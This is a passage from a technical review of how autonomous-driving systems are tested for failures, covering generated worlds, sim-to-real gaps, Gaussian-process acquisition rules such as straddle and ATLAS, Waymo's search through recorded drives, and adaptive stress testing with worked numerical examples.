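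The car's label is fairly reliable because its pixels don't change, but the rest of the image has no labels. If the diffusion model adds a second car at the roadside, the detector's correct box around it will count as a false positive, just like a box around a pedestrian the annotator missed. The image-similarity measures in step 5 would not catch this, so someone has to check the images.

Leaving the object untouched also makes some images physically wrong. Real fog also lies between the camera and the car, so it dulls both the car and the background. A car photographed in sunshine and pasted into a night scene still has sunlight on it. Some images also contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects. Zarei and colleagues found that failing images resembled the original photograph about as much as the other generated images did, and took this as a sign that the failures weren't especially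 unrealistic. But the result could be the same if both groups were equally unrealistic.

### Generated worlds

Driving companies now generate whole drives. Waymo (2026) announced a "world model", a network that generates an environment and updates it as the vehicle acts. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and produces camera and lidar data. Engineers control it through driving inputs, the layout of roads and road users, and plain language. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Waymo says it can explore situations its fleet never observed because Genie was trained on a very large and diverse set of videos.

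Other generative models have similar aims. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates multi-camera video from specified vehicle motion, traffic, surroundings and road features. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve built the next version specifically for evaluation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) generates seven synchronised camera views of cases that are rare in collected driving data. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* argues that simulators reconstructed from recordings struggle with novel scenes, and offers a generative model as the remedy.

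Such models let the search reach more inputs, but they don't remove the limit. Nobody has to build a 3D elephant any more, but a person or program still has to request one. The generator is also limited by its training data. Waymo says that its model transfers knowledge from ordinary video into lidar output. Its fleet presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants, so the simulated laser reflections from an elephant's skin are largely an extrapolation. They may be good enough to test whether the vehicle stops for a large unfamiliar object, but they are weak evidence about how the lidar network would classify a real elephant. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well generated drives predict real outcomes.

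In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for eleven other models. They gave each model up to 2 seconds of real driving video from 200 recorded situations and had it generate 16 continuations of each. They measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, both in the generated videos and in what really happened. If the continuations followed real-world odds, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated values, so it would be the lowest or highest in 2/17 of cases (11.8%). It was the lowest or highest in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model.

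In one example, which Liu and colleagues chose to show the problem, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 continuations. A failure search needs events like sudden braking, so testers who sample such a model at random could easily conclude that the system is safer than it is. The models may still be able to generate the braking, perhaps in the thousandth continuation or immediately if a tester requests it. But once testers request it, they can no longer use the model to estimate how often it happens, so they need a disturbance model, a separate probability distribution for such events.

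Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, want testers to validate a generated world before they count its results as safety evidence. They propose five levels:

- **L0:** the video looks plausible.
- **L1:** different actions by the vehicle lead to correspondingly different videos.
- **L2:** within declared conditions and a declared duration, the world's reactions match reality, and the simulator refuses anything else.
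- **L3:** testers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the driving system.
- **L4:** within the declared conditions, simulated results correlate with measured real ones.

In a test of the lower levels on two driving models, the model with the better-looking video followed the vehicle's actions less accurately. Two models is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a model can produce good-looking video without responding correctly to the vehicle's actions.

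L2 is a problem for the main selling point of generated worlds, which is that they can show events nobody has recorded. If nobody has recorded driving into a tornado, testers cannot check a generated one against a recording, and Oefinger and colleagues would not accept a pass there as evidence. A failure is more useful because testers can sometimes confirm it in another way. For example, if the detector misses a generated elephant, they can test it on photographs of real ones. Generated worlds therefore seem valuable for suggesting failures but, so far, weak at ruling them out. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

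### From the simulator to a test track

Conventional simulators have the same problem in a milder form. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, when a simulated failure does not occur in reality. Repeating simulated tests with a physical vehicle measures both directly, but it is expensive.

Fremont and colleagues did this with their hesitating-pedestrian scene. They simulated 1,294 versions of it and called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% were unsafe. They repeated seven of the versions at a track in California, using a Lincoln with the open-source driving software Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for some 25 runs.

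| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%) were unsafe when the simulated case was unsafe, and 14 of 15 (93.3%) were safe when the simulated case was safe. The 8 runs come from only two cases.

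If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to 99.8% for the second. Repeated runs of one case give little information about other cases, so the true uncertainty is larger. The numbers support the more modest claim that the simulator picked out riskier situations. If its results had been unrelated to those on the track, the probability that at least five of the six unsafe runs would land in the "unsafe" group would be only about 0.9%, again assuming independent runs.

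The track tests can't show that the simulator finds most of the unsafe cases. About 26 of the 1,294 cases were unsafe in simulation, and at a rate of 5 in 8, roughly 16 of them would be unsafe on the track. If 1 in 15 of the other 1,268 were also unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85. The real number is probably lower, because the one unsafe track run among cases that passed in simulation came from a case chosen for being close to failure. But with so many passed cases, even a small error rate can easily mean that the simulator missed more unsafe cases than the search found.

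Nobody tested a second group of simulated failures, which had long start delays, because it was harder to reproduce with the track equipment. Repeated runs also differed a lot, with the smallest distance in one case ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

There is even less evidence for perception. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs and attributed four to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception. The only run that ended in a collision was the one attributed to perception, in which the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

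### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Track tests are too slow for a search that needs hundreds of results, so some researchers combine simulators of different fidelity instead. The low-fidelity simulators in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) use simpler physics and take less compute. The one used with the driving software Autoware Mini also gives the software the true positions of all obstacles, so a search that used only that simulator could never find a case where the software fails to detect a pedestrian. The high-fidelity simulator for Autoware Mini produces lidar data that the software has to interpret.

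SimFusion first runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the simulators will agree on pass or fail. During the search, a scenario runs in the simulator that needs less compute if the classifier's predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the other one. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines and mutates the most dangerous scenarios to create the next batch.

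The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all the agreement was on passes, and they agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When one car cut in front of another, a search using only the simulator that needs less compute ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that the more compute-intensive simulator confirmed.

With the same time budget, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. Its trained classifier found only 17% to 22% more failures than choosing between the fast and slow simulators at random, so much of the benefit seems to come from using both. The method also misses failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, 20% failed in the emergency-braking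 scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The slow simulator, which determines whether a failure counts as confirmed, may also be wrong.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) takes a different approach, counting a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This should remove many false alarms, but it also discards any real perception failure that only one simulator renders in enough detail, and it cannot find a failure that all three miss.

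### Failures that appear only on hardware

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for failures in two driving systems using a small physical car, an indoor track and a simulated copy of both. One system detects obstacles with lidar and plans a path, while the other is a single network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They also tried mixed reality, in which the physical car drives while software inserts simulated objects into its live sensor data.

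| Driving system and course | Failures in simulation | In mixed reality | With the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and planner, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first two rows are false confidence and the third is a false alarm. To find what caused the failures in the first row, the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The physical car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data was clean. When the physical car drove on the track with fully simulated sensor data, it failed in 2 of 8 runs, and the collision happened at a different obstacle.

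Mixed reality matched the physical car's failure counts in all three rows. This is promising, but the counts are tiny, and driving a toy-sized car indoors is very different from driving on a motorway in the rain. Mixed reality also loses much of simulation's advantage for a search, because every test takes as long as a real drive and the background is limited to the room the car is in.

Some hardware failures are unrelated to the sensor input. According to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026), computing delays are a separate cause of the gap between simulation and reality, alongside physics and sensing, and the system that ranks best in simulation may not rank best on the track. A search that varies only the images will miss, for example, a detector that labels every frame correctly but too late for the car to brake.

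## Choosing the next test from a model of where failures lie

After testers choose an input space, they need a way to select the next test within it. They usually use a Gaussian process as the surrogate model, which gives a predicted failure score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every untested input x. An acquisition rule uses these values to rank the inputs, and different rules produce very different rankings.

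### From a few tests to a prediction everywhere

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that similar inputs get similar scores. A function called the kernel measures the similarity. For the runway search, Moss and colleagues used one of the simplest:

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ)

Similarity falls with the distance between two inputs, and the length scale ℓ sets how fast. The number s² is the variance of the score before any test. After n tests with scores y, the prediction for an untested input x is

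μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the tested inputs, K is the table of similarities among the tested inputs, I is the identity matrix, and v is the variance of the noise in the scores. The formulas assume an average score of zero before any tests.

One test is enough to see what they do. Suppose s = 1, there is no noise, scores above 0 are failures, and a foggy scene has scored −2. For a scene with similarity 0.5 to it, μ = 0.5 × (−2) = −1 and σ = √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. With similarity 0.9, μ = −1.8 and σ ≈ 0.44. A completely dissimilar scene keeps μ = 0 and σ = 1. The probability of failure is then

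P(x) = Φ(μ(x) / σ(x))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This gives 12% for the scene with similarity 0.5 and 50% for the dissimilar one. The 50% comes only from putting the starting average exactly at the threshold. Testers who expect failures to be rare can start lower, and with an average of −1 an unexplored scene would get 16%.

The scores y don't appear in the formula for σ, so, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out, the uncertainty depends only on where the tests were. If the foggy scene had scored +2, the first prediction would have been μ = +1, but σ would still be 0.87. The search can therefore calculate how much uncertainty a test will remove before running it. The drawback is that a surprising score doesn't raise σ. A failure in the middle of many passes should make testers suspicious of the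 whole neighbourhood, but σ there falls just as much as it would after another pass. Many methods re-estimate ℓ and s from the scores as the search goes on, which helps a little, but they usually have to use a single ℓ for the entire input space.

Perception scores can also jump. For example, when a box's confidence drops from 0.26 to 0.24, the scoring program discards the box, and the score may jump from 0.3 (a decent match) to 1. A Gaussian process will smooth this jump into a gradual change.

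The runway detector's score changed only in jumps, since it was 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. Moss and colleagues replaced the two scores with a fixed positive and a fixed negative number, fitted the Gaussian process to those, and used an S-shaped function to turn its predictions back into values between 0 and 1. This works, but near misses don't help, because a runway that the network barely detected gets the same score as one it detected easily.

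### Four rules and four picks

Take four candidate inputs, with the threshold at 0 and failures positive:

| Candidate | μ | σ | Probability of failure | Straddle score | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3% | −0.002 | Nearest the threshold |
| B | −1.0 | 0.9 | 13% | 0.764 | Straddle |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.604 | Highest μ |
| D | −3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6% | −0.648 | Highest σ |

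The rule "highest μ" selects C, which is practically certain to fail. This is fine for collecting failures, but the result will improve the surrogate very little. "Highest σ" selects D, where the predicted score is most uncertain, although the surrogate predicts that D will almost certainly pass. "Nearest the threshold" means the smallest |μ|, which selects A. The prediction for A is so precise that a failure is unlikely there too.

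The straddle rule picks the input with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x)|

For a threshold τ other than zero, |μ − τ| replaces |μ|. The factor 1.96 comes from the usual 95% interval, from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture, in which the straddle score is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of this interval and is negative if the threshold lies outside it. The interval for B runs from −2.764 to 0.764, so a test there could plausibly come out on either side of the threshold. The interval for A ends at −0.002, just below the threshold of zero.

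Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) introduced the straddle rule in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* to work on a problem in cosmology. They wanted to know which values of seven cosmological parameters fit the measured background radiation of the universe, and each test was a simulation that took about three minutes. They first compared acquisition rules on functions with a known answer. On a wavy function of two variables, the surrogate put 99% of points on the correct side of the threshold after 106 tests chosen by the straddle rule, 207 chosen by highest σ, or 617 chosen at random.

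Another rule in the comparison picked the input whose failure probability was closest to 50%, which in the example above would also be B. After 10,000 tests it still hadn't reached the target. Once it had found a point on the border, it kept picking inputs right beside that point and ignored the rest of the space. The highest-σ rule has a different weakness. It places many tests at the edges of the input space, where an input has tested neighbours on only one side. Bryan and colleagues warn that the straddle rule partly shares this weakness, because it also rewards a high σ.

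With four variables and a target of 95%, the straddle rule needed 1,265 tests, while random choice needed 6,254. But on a function with sudden jumps, the straddle rule needed 963 tests, more than the 740 needed by a rule that multiplied σ by the probability of a wrong classification.

The factor 1.96 is a convention, and changing it can change which test is chosen. In the example, the straddle rule would pick A with a factor of 1, B with any factor between about 1.1 and 6.6, and D with a factor of 10. On a function with two peaks, Inatsu and colleagues found that a factor of 1 kept the tests where the predicted score was close to the threshold, while a factor of 10 spread them almost evenly. They propose drawing a new factor at random in every round, about 1.25 on average. In their experiments this did as well as existing methods or better, and they also give a proof about the accuracy of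 the resulting map.

### The worst input and the whole failure region

The straddle rule is for mapping. If testers only want the single worst input, the standard tool is Bayesian optimisation, which often picks the input with the highest μ + λσ. With λ = 1.96, this equals the straddle score for every input the surrogate predicts will pass, because −|μ| = μ when μ is negative. The scores differ only for predicted failures. Candidate C scores 0.996 under the optimiser's rule, the highest of the four candidates, and −0.604 under the straddle rule.

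Suppose a detector fails badly in dense fog, with scores up to 5, and mildly against a low sun, with scores up to 1. An optimiser that has found the fog failures can't raise its best score by testing against a low sun, so nothing directs it to those tests, even though low sun may be far more common on the road. Bryan and colleagues note that searching around a local optimum doesn't work in general, since there may be several separate regions above the threshold.

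Level-set estimation aims to find all failures by sorting the entire input space into inputs above the threshold and inputs below it. Inatsu and colleagues sort by μ alone. An older method uses the interval instead and leaves an input undecided while the interval still contains the threshold. This seems better for safety testing because uncertain inputs aren't reported as settled. Inatsu and colleagues also weight each wrongly sorted input by its distance from the threshold, because mistakes farther from it are worse.

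The runway search used three rules to choose tests because its designers wanted both a good map of where failures lie and a large collection of failures, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. In the formulas below, p(x) is how likely input x is to occur in use, m(x) is the surrogate's predicted failure value for x, between 0 and 1, t is the round, and α is a constant.

- **Explore:** pick the highest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt).
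- **Refine the border:** pick the highest [m(x)(1 − m(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt). The product m(1 − m) is largest at m = 0.5.
- **Sample the interior:** draw an input at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x).

The exponent shrinks towards zero as t grows, which is why the preference for likely inputs fades.

Moss and colleagues tested combinations of these rules on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one of which was less likely to occur in use. They ran each combination five times, with 90 tests per run.

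| Rules | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Border only | 41% | 94% |
| Interior only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Using only the border rule gave a very poor estimate of the failure probability, and Moss and colleagues say this rule needs exploration to keep it from staying with one failure mode. Exploration alone gave nearly the best estimate but only about 4 failures to learn from, while the combination gave about 27. Sampling the interior found the most failures but still got the probability wrong by more than a fifth, so a high failure count can easily make a search look more thorough than it is.

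### ATLAS

The runway search had only two settings, few enough for a Gaussian process to work well. In October 2026, Gibson and colleagues published ATLAS, which works in rounds and is meant to do the same task with up to 100 settings.

1. **Set some tests aside.** Before the search, the algorithm tests inputs drawn evenly from the whole space. In the main experiments this took 112 of the 650 tests.
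2. **Fit the surrogate.** A Gaussian process learns from the tests that the search itself has chosen.
3. **Correct it.** The algorithm compares the surrogate's predictions with the true scores of the 112 inputs. A second Gaussian process, the residual model, learns these errors, and the algorithm subtracts its predictions from the surrogate's.
4. **Place boxes.** The algorithm chooses the centres of two boxes near the predicted border and two in the predicted interior of the failure region. A bonus for distance keeps the boxes apart.
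5. **Test inside the boxes.** Each box has a small surrogate of its own, which picks inputs by similar rules. To correct these local models, the algorithm leaves out one of their tests at a time and predicts it from the others, so no further tests are necessary.
6. **Repeat** from step 2 until the budget runs out. The output is the corrected surrogate and all the failures found.

Step 3 corrects the surrogate because the search deliberately gathers data in unusual places, which can leave the surrogate badly wrong elsewhere. An earlier method corrected the acquisition rule instead. Correcting the surrogate is simpler because the same correction works for every acquisition rule that uses it.

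The usual rule for placing a border box is a straddle rule with twice the weight on uncertainty, 3.92σ − |μ|. The rule for an interior box is

1.96σ · [1 + P(1 − P)] + w · P

where P is the probability of failure and w is a weight that the user sets. This weight causes trouble. In the example with four candidates, w = 40 picks C, the near-certain failure, but w = 1 picks D, which will almost certainly pass. The reason is that σ has the units of the failure score while P is always between 0 and 1. If testers expressed the same scores in centimetres instead of metres, σ would grow a hundredfold, and even w = 40 would pick D.

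Gibson and colleagues tested ATLAS on three standard mathematical functions, with the threshold set so that failures filled 5% of the input space. The two baselines, AP2L and TRLSE, are recent level-set methods that concentrate on the border. The table gives the recall in 100 dimensions after 650 tests, averaged over 30 runs. Recall is the share of the true failure region that the final surrogate labels as failing, so it doesn't directly measure how many failures the search found.

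| Function | ATLAS | ATLAS, default weights | AP2L | TRLSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 20.8% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Rastrigin | 18.7% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Rosenbrock | 41.0% | 67.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Tuned ATLAS beat both baselines on all three functions, but it missed about four fifths of the failure region on two of them. Between 53% and 61% of the points it labelled as failing did fail, which is much better than guessing when failures fill 5% of the space. Recall was higher with ten dimensions, between 51% and 79%.

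ATLAS uses boxes that span half the range of every setting. In 100 dimensions, such a box holds only 0.5^100 of the space, or less than one part in 10^30, which is why 100 dimensions are so difficult.

The second column matters for anyone who wants to use the method. In the main results, w ranged from 40 to 5 million, depending on the function and the number of dimensions. Gibson and colleagues mostly set it to match the size of σ, which a tester could also do. But for Rastrigin in 50 dimensions they used a smaller weight because a larger one made the map worse. A tester who doesn't know the true failure region could hardly have noticed this, since the 112 random tests would contain only five or six failures. With one default setting for everything, recall on the 100-dimensional Rastrigin function fell to 3.5%, well below AP2L. Recall on Rosenbrock rose, but only about a quarter of the points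 that the surrogate labelled as failing were real failures. The baselines ran with their published settings, so the comparison probably favours ATLAS somewhat.

The correction step seems to be the most valuable part. Recall on Rastrigin in 100 dimensions was 0.2% without it and about 20% when 50 random tests were set aside for it. Fifty points give little information about where a failure region lies in a space this large, so the correction probably works mainly by shifting the surrogate's overall level. Setting aside 375 tests left too few for the search, and recall on Ackley dropped to 1.5%.

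Another comparison, on the same Rastrigin function, shows even more clearly than the runway researchers' test that a method can find many failures without mapping them well. When ATLAS used only interior boxes, 91% of its tests were failures, but its surrogate identified 0.6% of the failure region. With only border boxes, 1.5% of the tests were failures and the surrogate identified 16% of the region. With a mixture of both, the figures were 50% and 19%.

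Gibson and colleagues then searched for images that five classifiers get wrong. They searched over the internal code of an image generator, which was 32 numbers per image for the two simpler datasets. They had the generator produce images of one class, such as a stingray, and looked for images that the classifier would label as a particular other class, such as a great white shark. The failure score was the classifier's raw score for the wrong class minus its highest raw score for any other class. They used 20 such pairs of classes for each classifier and ran 650 tests for each pair.

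ATLAS found at least one failure for 85% to 100% of the pairs, about as often as the attack methods it was compared with, but it usually found fewer failures in total. On an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks, it averaged 115 failures per pair, compared with 145 for the attack method NES, 195 for the attack method SignHunter, and 15 for random choice. ATLAS's failures were more varied than SignHunter's, which sat in tight clusters, and NES's, which covered a smaller part of the space. A third method, BayesOpt, typically found its first failure sooner, but it stops after finding one.

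Nobody knows the true failure regions of these classifiers, so recall can't be calculated, and a well-spread set of failures may still miss most of those regions. The labels are also uncertain, because a generator prompted for a stingray doesn't always produce one. Looking at the failures together was still informative, because every "shark" was a picture of open ocean, which suggests that the classifier relied on the water.

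### Waymo's search through recorded drives

The search can also choose tests from a pool of recordings. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo method that searches 44,911 short segments of logged driving. The method tests a planner, so the failures are near-accidents rather than detection errors.

A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two recorded segments. The researchers therefore drew each segment's road layout, traffic and vehicle motion as a picture seen from above. A neural network trained to classify whether two pictures came from the same segment then turned each picture into 512 numbers. A second network compressed these to 12, because a Gaussian process is easier to compute with fewer dimensions.

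The simulator ran each segment 32 times with the planner in control. A segment's failure score is the 25th percentile of the smallest times to collision from those 32 runs. Sinha and colleagues counted segments scoring below 0.43 as failures, which came to 1% of the segments, or about 449.

The acquisition rule uses P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for a segment that could go either way and close to 0 for one whose result is nearly certain. The search picks the test that should most reduce the average of P(1 − P) over all segments. This may not be a test of the most uncertain segment, because testing an ordinary left turn also settles hundreds of similar left turns, while testing a bizarre segment may settle only that one. The average is also an upper bound on the variance of the surrogate's failure-rate estimate, so the same tests help find failures and estimate how common they are.

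"Multifidelity" means that the search can choose between a high-fidelity simulation and a low-fidelity one that takes less computation. Here both use the same simulator, but the high-fidelity option uses all 32 runs and the low-fidelity option uses 5 of them, which takes 5/32 of the computation. The surrogate models the low-fidelity score as the high-fidelity score plus an error, which has its own Gaussian process. The search then compares candidates by how much uncertainty they remove per unit of computation. Because the two options share a simulator, they presumably agree much better than two simulators with different physics or sensors would.

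The search started with random segments that took as much computation as 20 full evaluations, followed by two chosen batches that took as much as 15 each. It then used the surrogate to draw about 2,250 segments for the compute-intensive simulator, favouring those with a high P, and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling.

| How the 2,250 segments were chosen | Failing segments found | Relative variance of the failure rate |
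|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| By difficulty for earlier planners | 5.1% | 0.054 |
| Surrogate from random tests, costly simulator | 36.8% | 0.057 |
| Surrogate from random tests, both simulators | 46.0% | 0.014 |
| Surrogate from chosen tests, costly simulator | 38.8% | 0.010 |
| Surrogate from chosen tests, both simulators | 51.1% | 0.009 |

This is the basis for Waymo's main result, finding ten times as many issues as either random draws or importance sampling by difficulty. The full method found roughly 230 of the 449 failing segments (about 51%), while random draws found about 22. Sinha and colleagues still found 46.0% when they used the same surrogate but chose tests at random, so most of the gain came from the surrogate rather than the acquisition rule. The rule made a bigger difference to the failure-rate estimate, especially with the compute-intensive simulator alone,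 where it cut the variance by a factor of almost six.

The paper also reports a variance 15 times smaller than with random draws, which seems to overstate the improvement. Plain Monte Carlo testing has a relative variance of about 1/(nP) = 1/(2,250 × 0.01) = 0.044. The paper's random baseline has a relative variance of 0.135, probably because it gave the segments random scores and sampled according to those scores instead of drawing all segments with equal probability. Compared with 0.044, the improvement is about fivefold, which is still large.

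Testers who don't need to estimate the failure rate could catch about 80% of the failures by running the 5% of segments that the surrogate ranked as most dangerous. The 51% is lower because importance sampling has to leave some of the draws to chance.

With a failure rate of 1%, 50 random segments would contain a failure only about 40% of the time. The surrogate must therefore have learned largely from near misses, using them to predict which kinds of traffic reduce the time to collision. Learning from near misses requires a real-valued score, which is why Sinha and colleagues list that requirement among the method's limitations.

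The embedding would also have to change for a perception system. Waymo's embedding describes roads, traffic and motion, but not light or weather. Two drives with the same traffic, one under a grey sky and one into a low sun, would get nearly the same 12 numbers, so the surrogate would predict nearly the same score for both.

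## Training an adversary to produce likely failures

A Gaussian process can choose one fog level or one recorded drive at a time, but some crashes come from a series of small perception errors. If a detector misjudges a merging car's position in two directions, ten times a second, for five seconds, one test requires choosing 100 numbers. Even ATLAS usually missed most of the failure region in a space that large.

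The vehicle also reacts during the test. Placing the merging car a metre too far left may matter only in the half-second when a truck's software determines whether to brake, and an earlier error can shift that moment. A policy, which is a rule that picks the next error based on the current situation, can adapt to the shift, unlike a sequence fixed in advance. Researchers usually train the adversary's policy by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards.

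A learned adversary doesn't always find more failures than other methods. In the highway simulations of *Dynasto*, an evolutionary algorithm that fixed another car's manoeuvres in advance found more valid failures than an earlier learned adversary, which got the same reward for any crash. A learned adversary that got a bonus only for valid failures found more than either.

### Adaptive stress testing

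Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a sequence of decisions. At step t the simulation is in a state s_t, which includes the positions and speeds of all vehicles. The adversary chooses a disturbance x_t, such as an error in a measured position, and the simulator computes the next state. A disturbance model p(x_t | s_t) says how likely that disturbance is to occur naturally. The goal is to find the sequence that maximises

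p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T)

among all sequences that end in a failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a general reward for this. In simplified form it is

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end,
- 0 at the end if the system has failed,
- −α − β·d at the end if it has not.

Here α is a large penalty, and d measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the final distance between the car and a pedestrian. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total reward ranks failures by the likelihood of the whole sequence.

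If α = 1,000 and β = 100, a run that avoids a collision by 2 metres, with log-likelihoods adding up to −5, scores −1,205. A run with the same total that avoids one by half a metre scores −1,055, so the adversary learns to get closer before it causes a crash. A crash with a total log-likelihood of −40 scores −40, and a more likely crash with a total of −15 scores −15.

The likelihood term also affects how the adversary spreads its errors. Suppose a tracker fails once its position errors add up to 8 metres, and each error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An error of x metres then lowers the log-likelihood by x²/2. One error of 8 metres lowers it by 32, but eight errors of 1 metre lower it by only 4 in total, so the term pushes the adversary towards many small errors rather than a single large one.

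Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that it can get stuck on a local optimum. The bound also applies to each failure separately, so many slightly less likely failures can add up to a much larger risk.

Many simulators don't let an outside program set each disturbance, or even see the full state. Lee and colleagues had this problem with prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so their adversary chose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. Each seed gives a particular draw from the disturbance model, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure. A method called Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the seeds tried so far and follows the branch with the highest

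Q + c·√(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward of runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the search took this branch, and c is a constant. After 100 visits, with c = 1, a branch taken 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30 and a branch taken twice gets 1.52. The search therefore returns to promising branches but keeps trying neglected ones.

### Simulated rain on a lidar

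*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) was an early application to perception. The researchers added simulated rain to lidar data from 123 real driving scenes recorded in clear weather. Raindrops can remove laser points, shift them or create false reflections. The system under test was a chain of three programs that detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted their paths. A tracking failure was a position error of more than 2 metres or a lost vehicle. A prediction failure occurred when the closest of the five most confident predicted paths ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's actual position.

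| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5–15 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 5–15 mm per hour, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Stress testing found failures in more scenes than random search each time, and its prediction failures were also more likely under the rain model. It took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random search with the same number of iterations, so its advantage would probably be somewhat smaller with equal computing time. In one failure, rain made a car that was accelerating straight ahead appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane, which could cause needless hard braking.

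An attack method that deletes the laser points most important to the detector produced failures in more scenes than stress testing did (69.1%), but those failures were much less natural. In a separate demonstration on a single car, the attack removed 112 points over the whole run, and the detector never detected the car. Stress testing removed 15 points in one time step. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted the car would drive the opposite way.

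The disturbance model in that demonstration removed each point independently with a probability of 0.1. Each extra missing point multiplies the likelihood by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the 97 extra points make the attack's result about 10⁹² times less likely. That number depends heavily on the assumption that points go missing independently. If a splash of dirty water can block a whole patch of the sensor, 112 missing points may be almost as likely as 15.

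### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Stress testing looks for the most likely failure, while engineers usually want a varied collection. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, therefore trained a generator to draw disturbance sequences from the distribution

p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) · f(x)

where x is now a whole sequence and f(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The generator is a diffusion model, like the image generators described earlier, but it turns random noise into a sequence of disturbances.

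1. **Sample.** Draw sequences from the disturbance model, 10,000 in the experiments.
2. **Score.** Run each sequence in the simulator and compute its failure score.
3. **Keep the worst.** Set a cut-off so that a fixed fraction of the sequences, such as the worst half, lies beyond it.
4. **Retrain the generator.** Train it on the bad sequences from all rounds so far, together with their scores, so that it learns to produce a sequence for a requested score.
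5. **Request worse ones.** Ask for new sequences with scores spread evenly between the cut-off and the failure threshold, and go back to step 2. Stop once the cut-off has reached the failure threshold.

The requests in step 5 greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. In a toy problem with a failure probability of 3.5 in 100,000, just keeping the worst half each time would take about 15 rounds to reach the failures. The method took 4 on average, or 8 with a generator that couldn't take a requested score.

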